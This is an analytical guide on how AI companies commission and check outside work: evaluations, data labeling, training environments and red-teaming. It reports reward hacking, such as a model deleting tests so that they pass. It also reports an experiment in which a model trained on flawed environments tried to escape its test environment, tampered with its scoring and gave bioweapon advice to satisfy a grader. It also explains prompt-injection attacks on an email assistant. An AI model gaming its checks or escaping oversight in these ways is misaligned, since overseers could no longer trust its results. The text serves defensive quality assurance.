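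According to ONR, decisions about using and managing contractors contributed directly to several accidents and near misses. Its examples include the construction of reactors at Flamanville in France and Olkiluoto in Finland, the 2005 Buncefield oil depot explosion and the 2010 Deepwater Horizon explosion. ONR does not analyse these cases, so they are better evidence that contracting can go wrong than that these rules would have prevented the failures.

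AI companies have no equivalent of the nuclear site licence, which is the biggest gap in the analogy. ONR attaches conditions to that licence by law. One condition requires the operator to maintain adequate money and staff and to control any reorganisation that could affect safety. An operator that wants to contract out much of its technical work must assess what it might lose and share the assessment with ONR. An AI company can adopt all these rules voluntarily, but its board can drop them as soon as they become inconvenient.

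### The Oxford proposal

Thurnherr and colleagues consider the narrower question of who should develop an evaluation. Developing one means working out how a model might cause harm, turning that into something testable, writing the tasks, planning the elicitation (the effort to bring out the model's full ability) and deciding how to judge the answers. Another organisation may then run the test, though the memo acknowledges that development and running are hard to separate, because interpreting the results often requires knowing how the test was made.

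The memo compares four approaches to developing tests. A government AI safety institute can develop the test itself, which gives it independence and access to classified information but costs a lot and does little to build outside expertise. It can work with contracted experts, which brings in special skills but takes time to coordinate. Institutes or AI companies can give grants to outside groups, which encourages experiments and lets several groups repeat each other's work, but gives the funder less control over quality. AI companies can also develop tests themselves, which they have the expertise to do cheaply, but they gain from a favourable result.

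The memo lists eight criteria for choosing between these approaches (nine, according to its abstract). Four concern the risk: what expertise it requires, how sensitive the information is, how urgent the test is, and how important it is that the developer really wants to prevent the harm. The other four concern the method: how much access to the model it needs, what it costs, what technical skills it takes, and how easily someone else can verify that it works. Officials first identify who could develop the test, then look for the quickest of them that is independent enough. A company with a conflict of interest may still be acceptable if outsiders can verify its work.

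In one worked example, a test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, the memo recommends development inside government because the work may need classified information and extensive access to the model. For a study of whether a model helps people with biological tasks using unclassified information, it recommends funding several outside groups and possibly requiring companies to develop tests that others can verify. It recommends the same for tests of cyber misuse that need only ordinary access to the model. The last two examples differ in how specialised the skills are but get the same recommendation, so the choice seems to depend mostly on secrecy and access. The memo acknowledges that its framework is not detailed enough to settle every case.

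Employees of Apollo Research and SecureBio, which develop evaluations and might benefit from public grants, helped write the memo, as did an employee of the British institute. Their involvement is no reason to reject the proposal, but another group might have put more weight on the cost of supporting a market of small testing firms.

An AI company can use the memo's criteria to see where outsiders would help it most. The main advantage of outside work is independence, since few people would believe a reassuring safety result that came from the company alone. Outsiders also offer a wider range of skills. A company that tests for biological, cyber and fraud risks could not keep leading specialists in all three busy throughout the year. Outsiders can also be faster when they already have a suitable test. Under the memo's criteria, urgency can override most other considerations, so the job goes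 to whoever can finish first.

In-house work is usually faster when the test must change with the model. Some elicitation involves trying something, seeing how the model responds and trying again, so the people who develop the test need about as much access as those who run it. Employees can get that access without negotiating for it, and they can see training details that the company would not show a supplier. They also remember why the last test failed. For its most serious risks, a company will therefore often want its own team to develop tests continually and an outside team to test the model before release with methods the company did not choose.

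### Choosing a supplier

ONR expects a licensee to check that a contractor has enough competent people, a recognised quality system and a good safety record, and to give it only work it has shown it can do. The contractor's staff should be as well qualified as the licensee's own would be in the same role. An AI company can learn more from a trial than from certificates. The company might give a red team an older model whose weaknesses it already knows and count how many the team finds. The contract should then require the vendor to use the same people for the real work, because it might otherwise use its best staff to win the contract and cheaper staff to carry it out.

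Subcontracting makes vendors harder to oversee. An annotation vendor may pass work to a second firm that recruits freelancers, and the people the AI company deals with may not know who writes the labels. ONR wants nuclear licensees to avoid unnecessarily long supply chains and to apply the same requirements at each level. Jones adds that a firm in the middle has to be an "intelligent contractor", able to understand what its customer needs, as well as an intelligent customer for whatever it buys. An AI company can insist on approving subcontractors and on giving its instructions directly to the annotators. ONR also warns about suppliers that substitute counterfeit goods for genuine ones. In data work, the counterfeit might be an answer that a hired expert copied from a chatbot.

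To find conflicts of interest, a buyer should ask who owns the supplier, who its other customers are, and whether it also sells training data for the ability it will measure. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that an evaluator that depends on repeat business from AI companies has a reason to be lenient. They suggest that a public body could negotiate access to models on the evaluator's behalf and review the contracts. A conflict matters more when the buyer can't check a safety test's results than when it is buying labels that it can check itself.

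AI companies often share suppliers. An evaluator that has tested five companies' models knows more about how models fail than one that has tested a single company's, and customers can split the cost of a rare specialist. But one customer's secrets may reach another, and one mistake can affect every customer, as when three customers of one testing firm were exposed to the same fault in 2026. Rival labs that all use the same test also share its limitations.

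### When a rival buys into the supplier

Scale AI's customers included many of the leading AI companies, Meta among them. In June 2025 Meta announced a $14.3 billion investment in Scale and recruited its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as O'Brien (2025) reported for the Associated Press. According to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025), the 49% stake carried no voting rights. This limited Meta's formal control, but Scale's other customers still had to consider that a competitor would profit from their spending and now employed the person who had run their supplier.

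Google, Scale's largest customer, reportedly reacted most strongly. It accounted for $150 million of Scale's $870 million revenue in 2024 and had planned to spend $200 million in 2025. Verdict, citing Reuters, reported that Google intended to leave and had begun talking to Scale's competitors. heise online's *After Meta entry*, also citing Reuters, reported that Microsoft was considering leaving too.

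OpenAI's case is less clear. In mid-June its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that it would keep working with Scale and stressed the value of having a variety of vendors (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI plans to continue working with Scale AI*). Three days later, Fortune reported that a spokesperson had confirmed OpenAI was phasing out that work (*OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*, 2025). But OpenAI had started to reduce the work before Meta's investment, and Scale met only a small fraction of its data needs. OpenAI denied that it was acting out of fear for its trade secrets (TechRepublic, *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment*).

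Customers had other reasons to be unhappy. TechRepublic also reported that Scale had left confidential training materials for Meta, Google and xAI in online documents that anyone could open and, in some cases, edit. Scale also faced complaints about the quality of its data, so it is hard to say how much of the lost business was due to Meta.

It is also unclear how complete the departures were. In November 2025 Scale's finance chief said it still worked with "all the major AI labs and tech companies" but would not discuss particular customers, according to Newsio's *Scale AI's life after Meta deal has been rocky* (2025). Scale AI's *Scale's Next Era* describes the data business as profitable and the second half of 2025 as its best period of the year.

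Scale has since put more effort into applications for businesses and governments. In July, *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* (Dina, 2026) reported that applications were on track to overtake data within 18 months. In early December 2026, Scale confirmed job cuts in its frontier data team. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026), relaying a Business Insider report, puts the cuts at dozens and describes the team as serving OpenAI and Google, among others. If that description is current, those companies' break with Scale was less complete than the 2025 reports suggested.

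ONR lists mergers and acquisitions among the events that can disrupt a purchasing strategy. Leaving Scale was a small adjustment for OpenAI, but Google had to place up to $200 million of work elsewhere. A large customer can prepare by keeping its instructions, gold items and past labels in a form another vendor could use. It can also require notice of a change in ownership and the right to have its data deleted.

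### Labelers on the payroll

A company can avoid some of these problems by employing its own labelers, as Elon Musk's xAI did. But in September 2025, xAI dismissed at least 500 of them, mostly generalists, according to a Business Insider report relayed by Reuters' *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators* (2025). Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* reported that the cuts reduced the team from 1,500 to about 1,000. xAI had tested its labelers in subjects such as coding, finance and medicine, and in red-teaming its chatbot, Grok. It announced that it would expand its specialist team tenfold, according to Outlook Business' *Elon Musk’s xAI Lays Off at Least 500 Staff*.

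That plan soon changed. After SpaceX acquired xAI in early 2026, Musk said he was rebuilding xAI from the ground up, according to *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Bloomberg reported on June 3 that xAI had paused hiring after spending the first months of the year recruiting accountants, scientists and comedians (*Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot*, 2026). Within a week, an engineer from SpaceX's satellite-internet service had replaced the head of the Grok training team, which still had hundreds of experts, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026).

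Replacing generalists with specialists fits the sorting procedure because everyday comparisons are easy to buy and check. But a team that loses a third of its members, changes its purpose, stops hiring and gets a new head within nine months may not remember much about why it labels things the way it does. ONR would ask a nuclear operator to plan for such losses among both its own staff and its contractors' staff.

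Meta instead drafted engineers from its own Applied AI unit to label data, a year after buying its stake in Scale. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) reported that the 6,500-person unit was in open revolt and that even Meta's chief technology officer called the reorganisation "atrocious". Good engineers can probably judge code better than most annotators, but they are expensive and may leave. They may also label carelessly if they resent the work, so the company should check their labels as it would a vendor's.

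## Specifying and checking labels and expert-written training data

Whether the labelers are a vendor's freelancers or a lab's own engineers, someone at the buying company has to explain what a good label is and check whether the workers are producing it. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) collects the standard advice on how to do this and examines how often researchers follow it. The sample included 298 papers that introduced text datasets made by human annotators. Of these, 22% mentioned a pilot study, 18% annotator training and 9% gold items. Klie and colleagues rated quality control as subpar in about 30%. One researcher did all the rating, and some papers may not have reported every step taken. But the sample came from leading conferences, so Klie and colleagues suspect that practice elsewhere is worse.

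### The guideline and the pilot

The guideline is the buyer's explanation of how to choose between labels. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes a current guideline for contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers to real users. The contractors read a user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, and rate and critique a set of answers. A reviewer can use the summary to see whether a strange rating came from misreading the request or from misjudging the answers. OpenAI wants the answers to be helpful and accurate, in a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm," and wants ChatGPT to flatter users less.

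Those two wishes can conflict. Suppose a user asks for comments on a business plan that will probably lose all their savings. One answer praises the idea and doesn't mention the risk until the third paragraph. Another names the risk at once, a little coldly. Sensible raters could disagree about which is better, so the guideline needs an example like this one, with the company's choice and the reason for it. The writer has to know what the company wants from the model, and must have read enough of its answers to guess which hard cases will come up. Otherwise the guideline will consist mostly of adjectives, and raters will keep asking the same questions or make up their own rules.

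The company will find the gaps fastest if its own people try the job. Klie and colleagues recommend that experts or project managers label the first pilot batches and choose as many difficult and borderline cases as possible. Two or three employees might independently label the same hundred items. This exposes unclear rules and shows how long an item takes, which the company needs to know before it agrees on a price or a deadline.

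High agreement in an in-house pilot can also be misleading, because insiders may be relying on unwritten knowledge that the vendor's workers lack. A second pilot with a few of those workers is therefore worth the delay. A company that skips both pilots will usually discover the gaps in its guideline after it has paid for thousands of labels. It then has to rewrite the guideline mid-job and decide what to do with the labels made under the old one.

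### Measuring and settling disagreements

After the pilot, the company compares the labels. The percentage of answers on which two people agree is easy to calculate but can be misleading when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two employees mark the same 1,000 answers as "flattering" or "not flattering." Each chooses "not flattering" 90% of the time, and they agree on 900 answers. Two people who chose labels at random in those proportions would still agree on about 820.

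Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Its formula is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share that chance would produce. Here the two would both choose "not flattering" by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of answers and both choose "flattering" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so pₑ is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The raw labels show what has gone wrong. Between them the two employees marked 150 answers as flattering, but only 50 of those were the same answers. If both labels had been equally common, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.8.

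By one widely used scale, 0.44 is "moderate" agreement. Klie and colleagues warn that such scales are arbitrary, and that kappa can be low even when raw agreement is nearly perfect. Among the papers they examined that reported an agreement figure, more than half gave no interpretation of it. A company that contractually requires a kappa of at least 0.8 without knowing how common each label will be may set a target that even careful workers can't meet.

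Someone has to read the hundred disagreements. If the two employees keep disagreeing about answers that begin with a compliment, the guideline needs a rule about compliments. If one of them stopped marking anything as flattering halfway through, that person probably got tired. Other answers could reasonably be given either label, and the company may want to keep both, because a single label would hide the difference of opinion. The person who settles these cases needs to know the subject and have the authority to decide what the company wants. When nobody has both, companies usually take a majority vote instead. That works well for simple items, but two generalists can outvote a pharmacist who knows that a dose is wrong.

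High agreement between labelers shows that they apply the guideline in the same way. The labels can still be wrong if the guideline is bad.

### Screening, training and gold items

Vendors often screen workers by their record, such as how many tasks they have completed and how many of those customers accepted. Klie and colleagues cite research that found no clear relation between such filters and the quality of the work. They prefer a paid test on a small set of real tasks. The buyer should write or at least approve that test, since the vendor may not know which mistakes matter most.

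Experts also need training, although only one of the papers mentioned giving them any. A cardiologist knows heart disease but won't know when the company wants the model to stop answering and tell the user to call an ambulance. The trainer should be someone who did the pilot, because the pilot shows which rules people misunderstand. Without good training, workers learn on the job, and the labels from their first week will not match those from their third.

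Once the work is under way, the buyer can measure accuracy with gold items, but 20 items are too few to reliably tell strong workers from weak ones. If the pass mark is 18 out of 20, a worker who is right 80% of the time will pass about one time in five, and a worker who is right 95% of the time will fail about 8% of the time. With 100 items and a pass mark of 90, each of these errors happens only about 1% of the time or less. The buyer also has to replace the items regularly, because workers compare notes and learn to recognise them.

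When several reliable workers fail the same gold item, the buyer should first suspect the answer key, and checking the key takes someone who knows the subject. In the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union report on American data workers, a business specialist who had worked for Scale's platform Outlier describes being marked down by a reviewer without that expertise. The worker says managers usually advised submitting more good tasks to raise the average rather than appealing. This is one person's account, but a buyer could easily look into such cases by asking the vendor for every appeal and having its own specialist read a few.

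Gold items also tend to be easier than the rest of the job, because an item needs an undisputed answer to qualify. A worker's score on them is therefore likely to overstate somewhat how accurate their other work is.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

If several people label each item, the buyer can estimate each person's accuracy without any known answers. The standard method is Dawid and Skene's, published in 1979. A program starts by treating the majority's answer to each item as correct. For each possible answer, it then calculates how often each worker gives each label to the items where that answer seems correct. Next, it re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to the workers who seem more reliable. It repeats these two steps until the estimates barely change.

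A small example shows why this works. Three workers answer yes-or-no questions. The first and second agree on 74% of them, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. If they make mistakes independently, each is as accurate when the right answer is yes as when it is no, and all do better than guessing, then the only accuracies that fit are 90%, 80% and 70%. For instance, the first two agree when both are right (0.9 × 0.8 = 72%) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.2 = 2%), which makes 74%.

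A buyer can use the same reasoning to find workers who aren't trying. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a contractor for several AI companies described either choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. When there are two answers to choose from, someone who guesses agrees with every other worker about half the time, and someone who deliberately picks the worse answer agrees with good workers less often than that. The contractor doubted that this did much damage, since hundreds of others were rating too. That is probably right if the buyer collects several ratings for each item and compares the workers, but if it buys only one rating per item, there are no others to offset a bad one.

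The method fails when workers share their mistakes. Suppose three workers always prefer the longer of two answers, and the longer answer is worse 30% of the time. They always agree, so the method estimates their accuracy at 100%, when it is really 70%. A fourth worker, who reads carefully and always chooses correctly, agrees with them on only 70% of the items, so the method estimates that worker's accuracy at 70%. Adding more workers who always prefer the longer answer would make these wrong estimates look more certain.

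People doing this work often make the same mistakes because they read the same guideline and may have had the same training. Only an outside standard, such as gold items written by someone who knows the subject, can reveal these mistakes. The buyer still needs someone to review the work, and can use the statistical method to decide whose to review first.

### Inspecting batches and sending work back

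If a vendor delivers 10,000 labels and the buyer has time to check only a few hundred, the buyer can use acceptance sampling, which means checking a random sample to decide whether to accept the whole batch. One strict rule is to check 149 labels and accept the batch only if none is wrong. If 2% of the labels in the batch are wrong, each sampled label has a 98% chance of being right, and the chance that all 149 are right is about 5% (0.98^149). The rule therefore rejects about 19 out of 20 such batches.

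That calculation assumes the inspector notices every mistake. If the inspector misses half of them, a batch with 2% errors looks like one with 1%, and its chance of passing becomes 0.99 to the power of 149, about 22%. The buyer may never realise this, because the paperwork looks the same in both cases.

The strict rule also penalizes good vendors, because it rejects more than half of the batches in which only one label in 200 is wrong. A company can avoid this by inspecting more labels and allowing a few errors, for example by checking 315 and accepting the batch if at most two are wrong.

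| Labels actually wrong | 149 items, no errors allowed | Same, inspector misses half | 315 items, two errors allowed | Same, inspector misses half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 47% pass | 69% pass | 79% pass | 95% pass |
| 1% | 22% | 47% | 39% | 79% |
| 2% | 5% | 22% | 5% | 39% |
| 4% | under 1% | 5% | under 1% | 5% |

The larger sample is fairer to good vendors, but it depends even more on the inspector catching mistakes. If the inspector misses half of them, 39% of batches with 2% errors will pass. The company can measure how much its inspectors miss by planting known mistakes. If an inspector misses half at random, doubling the first sample to about 300 items brings the risk of passing such a batch back to 5%. But checking more items won't help if the inspector doesn't know that a certain dose is dangerous, because they will miss that mistake every time.

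Something like this seems to have happened with TACRED, a dataset about relations between people and organisations. Its makers inspected 300 labels and estimated that 6.7%, or about 20, were wrong. Other researchers later checked the whole dataset and put the figure at 23.9%. At that rate, a random sample of 300 should contain about 72 wrong labels, and chance would rarely move the number by more than 15, so the sample size can't explain the gap. More likely, the two groups judged the labels by different standards, or the first group overlooked errors. Klie and colleagues use the case to argue for larger samples, and they recommend inspecting at least 500 items to estimate an error rate. That is still good advice in general, since the median in their papers was 200.

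The buyer should draw the sample itself, because a vendor that knows which items will be checked can take more care over those. The buyer should also know who labeled each item. If most of the errors come from two people, the vendor can take them off the project and redo their items. If everyone makes the same error on the same kind of item, the cause is probably the guideline, and sending the batch back without changing the guideline will produce the same labels again. The buyer has to fix the guideline, decide whether earlier batches need relabeling, and in fairness pay for the relabeling. Telling the two situations apart takes someone who understands the subject and the guideline. A company without such a person tends to return whole batches and ask for "higher quality."

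### Scale AI's work for Google and Meta

The best-known complaints about bought data concern Scale AI. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, summarises an investigation by Inc. magazine, which obtained internal documents about "Bulba Experts," a program in which Scale was supposed to use specialists to train Google's AI. According to the documents, contributors flooded the program with "spam" between March 2023 and April 2024. Scale's staff defined spam as gibberish, incorrect information and text from chatbots. Former contractors said that many spammers were still paid, and that some who got caught came back by disguising their location. A former manager who approved contributors' work recalled that the team assigning workers once "dumped 800 spammers" into a single group.

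The same manager said that clients required certain degrees for some projects but that nobody checked whether the workers had them. Scale's response to the spam was crude. Some of its memos told staff to reject or remove contributors from particular countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. Supervisors were also advised to run entries through ZeroGPT, a program that tries to detect text from ChatGPT.

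Scale told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies, and that the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before anything reached customers. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a vendor can have a serious spam problem and still filter most of it out before delivery. The published evidence does not show how much bad data Google received or what Google's own checks found. A buyer in Google's position could have found out by planting gold items that only a real specialist would get right, and by interviewing a few of the supposed specialists.

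The evidence about Meta is weaker. casilli.fr's *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership* (2025) relays a TechCrunch report that Meta, a few months after investing in Scale, had found Scale's data below the promised standard and was turning to Mercor and Surge. The post is openly hostile to Scale, calling the business a Ponzi scheme, and includes no reply from either company. If the report is right, Meta still had to check the data it received, despite its large stake in the supplier. Using several vendors makes checking easier, because the company's specialists can compare the vendors' work on the same tasks without knowing which vendor produced it.

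The post also cites an investigation by Africa Uncensored, which found that Scale had recruited thousands of people with strong qualifications and left them idle for months while lower-paid workers did the labeling. One worker with a doctorate told the Communications Workers of America that people without advanced degrees ended up doing the same tasks. A buyer that pays for experts should therefore ask who did each task rather than rely on a list of the vendor's recruits.

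### Labelers who use chatbots

Spam is easy to recognise when someone looks at it, but text from a chatbot is harder to catch because it is often good. In an early experiment, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise scientific abstracts, and estimated from their typing and text that 33–46% used a chatbot. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, then ran similar experiments on Prolific, a platform that many researchers use, and estimated that about a third of workers there used one.

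The second team also tested ways to stop workers from using chatbots, randomly assigning 720 workers to different conditions. Of those given no special instructions, an estimated 27.6% used a chatbot. The estimate fell to 15.9% when the researchers directly asked workers not to use one and also showed the text as an image to prevent copying. Politely asking workers to write in their own words had no clear effect. The researchers caught 31 workers by the most reliable signs, such as impossibly fast work, but only 11 of them admitted using a chatbot afterwards.

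The chatbot summaries contained more of the essential keywords than the human ones, 40.1% against 31.2%. A buyer that judged each summary separately would therefore have preferred the chatbot's work, and gold items might have given the workers who cheated the highest scores. But the chatbot summaries were also much more alike, which a buyer would notice only by looking at the whole set. A buyer that wanted to learn how different people respond would have paid for several hundred responses from one chatbot. If the workers all use the same chatbot, their mistakes will also match, and Dawid and Skene's method fails when that happens.

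These experiments are three years old and used a task that chatbots do easily, so the percentages don't transfer to expert work in 2026. Newer evidence shows that the problem persists, but doesn't measure how large it is. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, including 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed chatbot use. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that some of the others had missed it. Nine respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey. People who worry about the problem were probably more likely to take part.

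Of the 44 researchers who had noticed chatbot use, 28 mentioned recognizing the writing style and 28 mentioned suspiciously fast work. Only five used detection software, which Velutharambath and colleagues consider too unreliable to show whether someone used a chatbot. Half of the 10 researchers who had expected chatbot use but taken no precautions did not know what to do about it.

OpenAI's projects have the same difficulty. Cox found in September 2026 that employers had dismissed several contractors on these projects for using AI. One contractor said "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Under their instructions, reviewers may not use detection software, because it is considered unreliable, and must judge the overall pattern rather than one clue. They look for repeated words, AI-style punctuation and very quick work. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed,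 said its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes experts when it confirms a violation.

The instructions also tell reviewers not to explain to workers why they suspect AI use, because the explanation would make it easier to hide. This is sensible but hard on honest people who write in a style similar to AI's, since they can't respond to reasons they haven't been told. The buyer could hear these workers' appeals itself and ask them to do a similar task on a video call. This reveals nothing about the signs reviewers look for, and is difficult to pass without the skill the task requires.

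The buyer also has to decide whether chatbot use matters for the job. About half of the people who answered a question about this for Velutharambath and colleagues thought chatbot use was acceptable in some situations, such as polishing grammar or looking up facts. A lab might let a chemist use a chatbot to correct the English in a question. It should be much stricter about preference labels, because it is paying for a person's judgement and would otherwise train its model on another model's output. The guideline should give examples of acceptable and unacceptable uses and ask workers to disclose what they used.

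### Checking tasks and training environments

Kappa is of little use for tasks that experts write from scratch, because two good experts will write different questions. Klie and colleagues describe an alternative called indirect validation, in which a second person does part of the job in reverse. For example, a second doctor answers a medical question without seeing the first doctor's answer. If the answers differ, either the question is ambiguous or at least one doctor is wrong, and a third specialist can find out which. A company that cannot find a second specialist may be unable to tell whether the first one is competent.

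The simulated workplaces that labs buy or build, known as environments, need checking for scoring flaws that the model may learn to exploit. For example, if the task is to repair some software and the scoring program only checks that all the tests pass, the model can pass by deleting the tests instead of repairing the software. An engineer can look for such flaws before training starts by submitting a correct solution, which should pass, and then an empty one and a few dishonest ones, which should fail. During training, somebody should read the highest-scoring attempts, since the model learns most from those.

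Even a lab with extensive expertise can fall behind on these checks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze changes to its environments for about a month, rebuilt the review process and required every repaired environment to pass a new certification. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments it was using, for problems including broken tasks, wrong settings and "reward hacking," in which a model earns a high score without doing what the task intended. It put them back only after repairs. The company does not say which of the flagged environments it had bought from vendors, so the figure does not measure vendors' quality.

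Anthropic also found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed valid warnings from its automated monitors as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training too long. Reviewers who see many false alarms may get used to dismissing warnings, and a reviewer who doesn't know how an environment works has little basis for recognizing a valid one. Anthropic responded by tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning, and it expects the people who built the environments to help make the warnings more precise. A company that buys environments can write a similar duty into the contract, requiring the vendor's engineers to answer each warning and the buyer's engineers to approve the answer.

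To learn what such flaws can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, tampered with its own scoring and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building biological weapons. The company's released models did not behave as badly in the same cybersecurity simulations. The experiment used a much higher concentration of bad environments than any lab would knowingly use, so it doesn't show how much harm a few of them would cause in a normal training run. It does show that faulty tasks can teach a model harmful behavior, in addition to wasting the money spent on them.

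### Pay, time limits and instructions

Much poor work has causes that the workers can't control. The Communications Workers of America surveyed 160 American data workers and interviewed 15. The survey respondents' median pay was $15 an hour. Most had to meet an average time for each task, and more than half of those said the time was often too short to do the task accurately. About 46% got tasks they weren't adequately trained for at least several times a week. The report's headline figure of 87% includes everyone who did not answer "never." Only 14% found the standards for keeping their job completely clear.

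The union campaigns for these workers, and the people who answered may have been unhappier than most. The survey did not measure label quality. But some complaints describe tasks that nobody could do well. A worker for the vendor Telus had five minutes to check whether a video broke the rules, even if the video lasted three hours. A rater in Texas had to reach 97% accuracy with instructions that didn't cover many of the answers that came up. A fact checker in Florida saw three or four revisions of the instructions in quick succession, and guessed that three quarters of all unusable work comes from poor instructions.

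A buyer that has done its own pilot can spot such problems remotely. Suppose its employees needed 12 minutes per item, but the vendor allows five and pays $15 an hour for that time, or $1.25 per item. A worker who took the full 12 minutes would earn $6.25 an hour, so most people will hurry, guess or use a chatbot. The buyer can ask for the time spent on each item and look for workers whose times cluster just under the limit. It can then write a realistic time into the contract and require the vendor to pay for it. The buyer should keep checking the work even then, because higher pay alone won't ensure quality. One former contributor to the Google program recalled that "people made so much money" from it.

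Buyers sometimes say all this is the vendor's responsibility. In 2023, raters working on Google's chatbot Bard through the contractor Appen complained that an automated system was flagging them for taking too long. Google denied this and added that Appen was responsible for all performance reviews, according to Fortune (2023). Appen may have been responsible under employment law, but Google was still going to train a model on whatever the raters produced in the time they had.

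Buyers can also cause these problems directly. Google used to encourage raters to skip specialised answers that they weren't qualified to judge. According to the Communications Workers of America, it changed the policy in late 2024 and told them to rate the parts they understood. Such a rule keeps the work moving, but the buyer loses a useful signal, because a skipped task is a sign that it has the wrong people or has allowed too little time. A rater for another Google contractor reported that a manager had warned them to work faster or lose the job, because the contractor had not yet won the project. A buyer that awards contracts to the fastest bidder should expect contractors to pressure raters in this way.

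Workers are often the best source of information about what is going wrong. The Bard raters could reach Google only through a comment box attached to each task, but even that is useful if someone at the buyer reads the comments every week and has the authority to change the guideline. If raters skip a third of the heart-disease questions, their comments will often show whether they need more time, a clearer rule or a cardiologist.

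## Commissioning a red team and judging what it missed

A buyer can check a label by labeling the item again. A red team's report is harder to check, because it lists only the failures the team found, and the buyer also needs to know about those it missed. A short list could mean that the model is robust, that the team was weak or that the buyer asked for the wrong thing.

### Writing the brief

Red-teaming exercises vary widely. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined 104 research papers and six early exercises, including Microsoft's on Bing Chat and OpenAI's on GPT-4. Some exercises targeted particular dangers, such as risks to national security, while others had testers look for anything harmful. Crowd workers had 30 to 50 minutes for each task, whereas two companies tested for six or seven months before release. The paper uses these differences to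 list questions to settle before, during and after an exercise, and a buyer can use the list as a first draft of its brief.

Suppose a company is about to release an assistant that reads a customer's email and can send replies. The company is worried about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read so that the model follows them instead of the user's.

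| To settle | Too vague | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Whose misuse | "Hackers" | A stranger who can email the customer but cannot log in |
| Version | "The assistant" | The version due for release, with its filters and email tools switched on |
| Access and time | "Two weeks" | Five people for two weeks, with up to 50 tries per attack and permission to read the filter's rules |
| A finding | "Harmful behavior" | The assistant sends private text to an address the customer did not choose |
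| Severity | "High, medium or low" | A scale with an example for each level, agreed before testing starts |

The version tested matters because many flaws lie in the product around the model. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which describes Microsoft's experience, treats attacks on the whole working system as the core of red-teaming. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes flaws that a test of the model alone would have missed. When the AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, it found product settings that let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation.

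OpenAI gave the Institute prototypes of its safeguards, let it read the reasoning of the models that monitor users, and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. These advantages, which no ordinary attacker has, let testers find more flaws in the time available but make it harder to judge how likely a real attacker is to find them. A buyer that wants both to find flaws and to judge that likelihood can start with generous access and then ask the team to repeat its best attacks from an ordinary account.

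People often disagree about what counts as a finding. About two thirds of the papers that Feffer and colleagues reviewed dealt with harms, such as hate speech, that people define differently. In June 2026, Anthropic publicly disputed a claim that someone had found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) for its new Claude Fable 5, SecurityWeek reported. A buyer and a red team can disagree in the same way about what the buyer owes. Someone on the buyer's staff should therefore write a few borderline examples into the brief and say which count as findings.

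To rate severity, a buyer could adapt the scale in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which graded harm in users' sessions from 0 to 10. A 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code; a 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database; and a 0 meant a change the user could fully undo. Such examples leave less room to argue about severity when a serious finding threatens the release date.

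### How a narrow brief produces a reassuring report

Some buyers define the job so narrowly that the red team can hardly find anything unexpected. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it. A government project had invited one of them, an outside expert, to test its chatbot. He received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of them. A chatbot could pass that test and still give dangerous advice to someone in distress, because the advice need not contain a listed term. A red-teamer at a social media company said that even his team's discussions covered only its assigned keywords.

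Managers can also narrow the work once it has started. The two interviewees who worked for firms that sell red-teaming both described pressure to let the defenders win. One team broke into a weather forecasting system and paused the sensors that supplied data to its AI. The defenders had no way to fix the flaw, and furious managers ordered the team to stop. Eleven interviewees said that red-teaming usually began only after the product was complete, when a serious flaw is most expensive to fix.

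These accounts come from a few mostly young workers, more than half of whom had under a year's experience. They can therefore show how a report becomes too reassuring, but not how often that happens. Better evidence is hard to get because companies keep most of this work confidential, as *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) points out.

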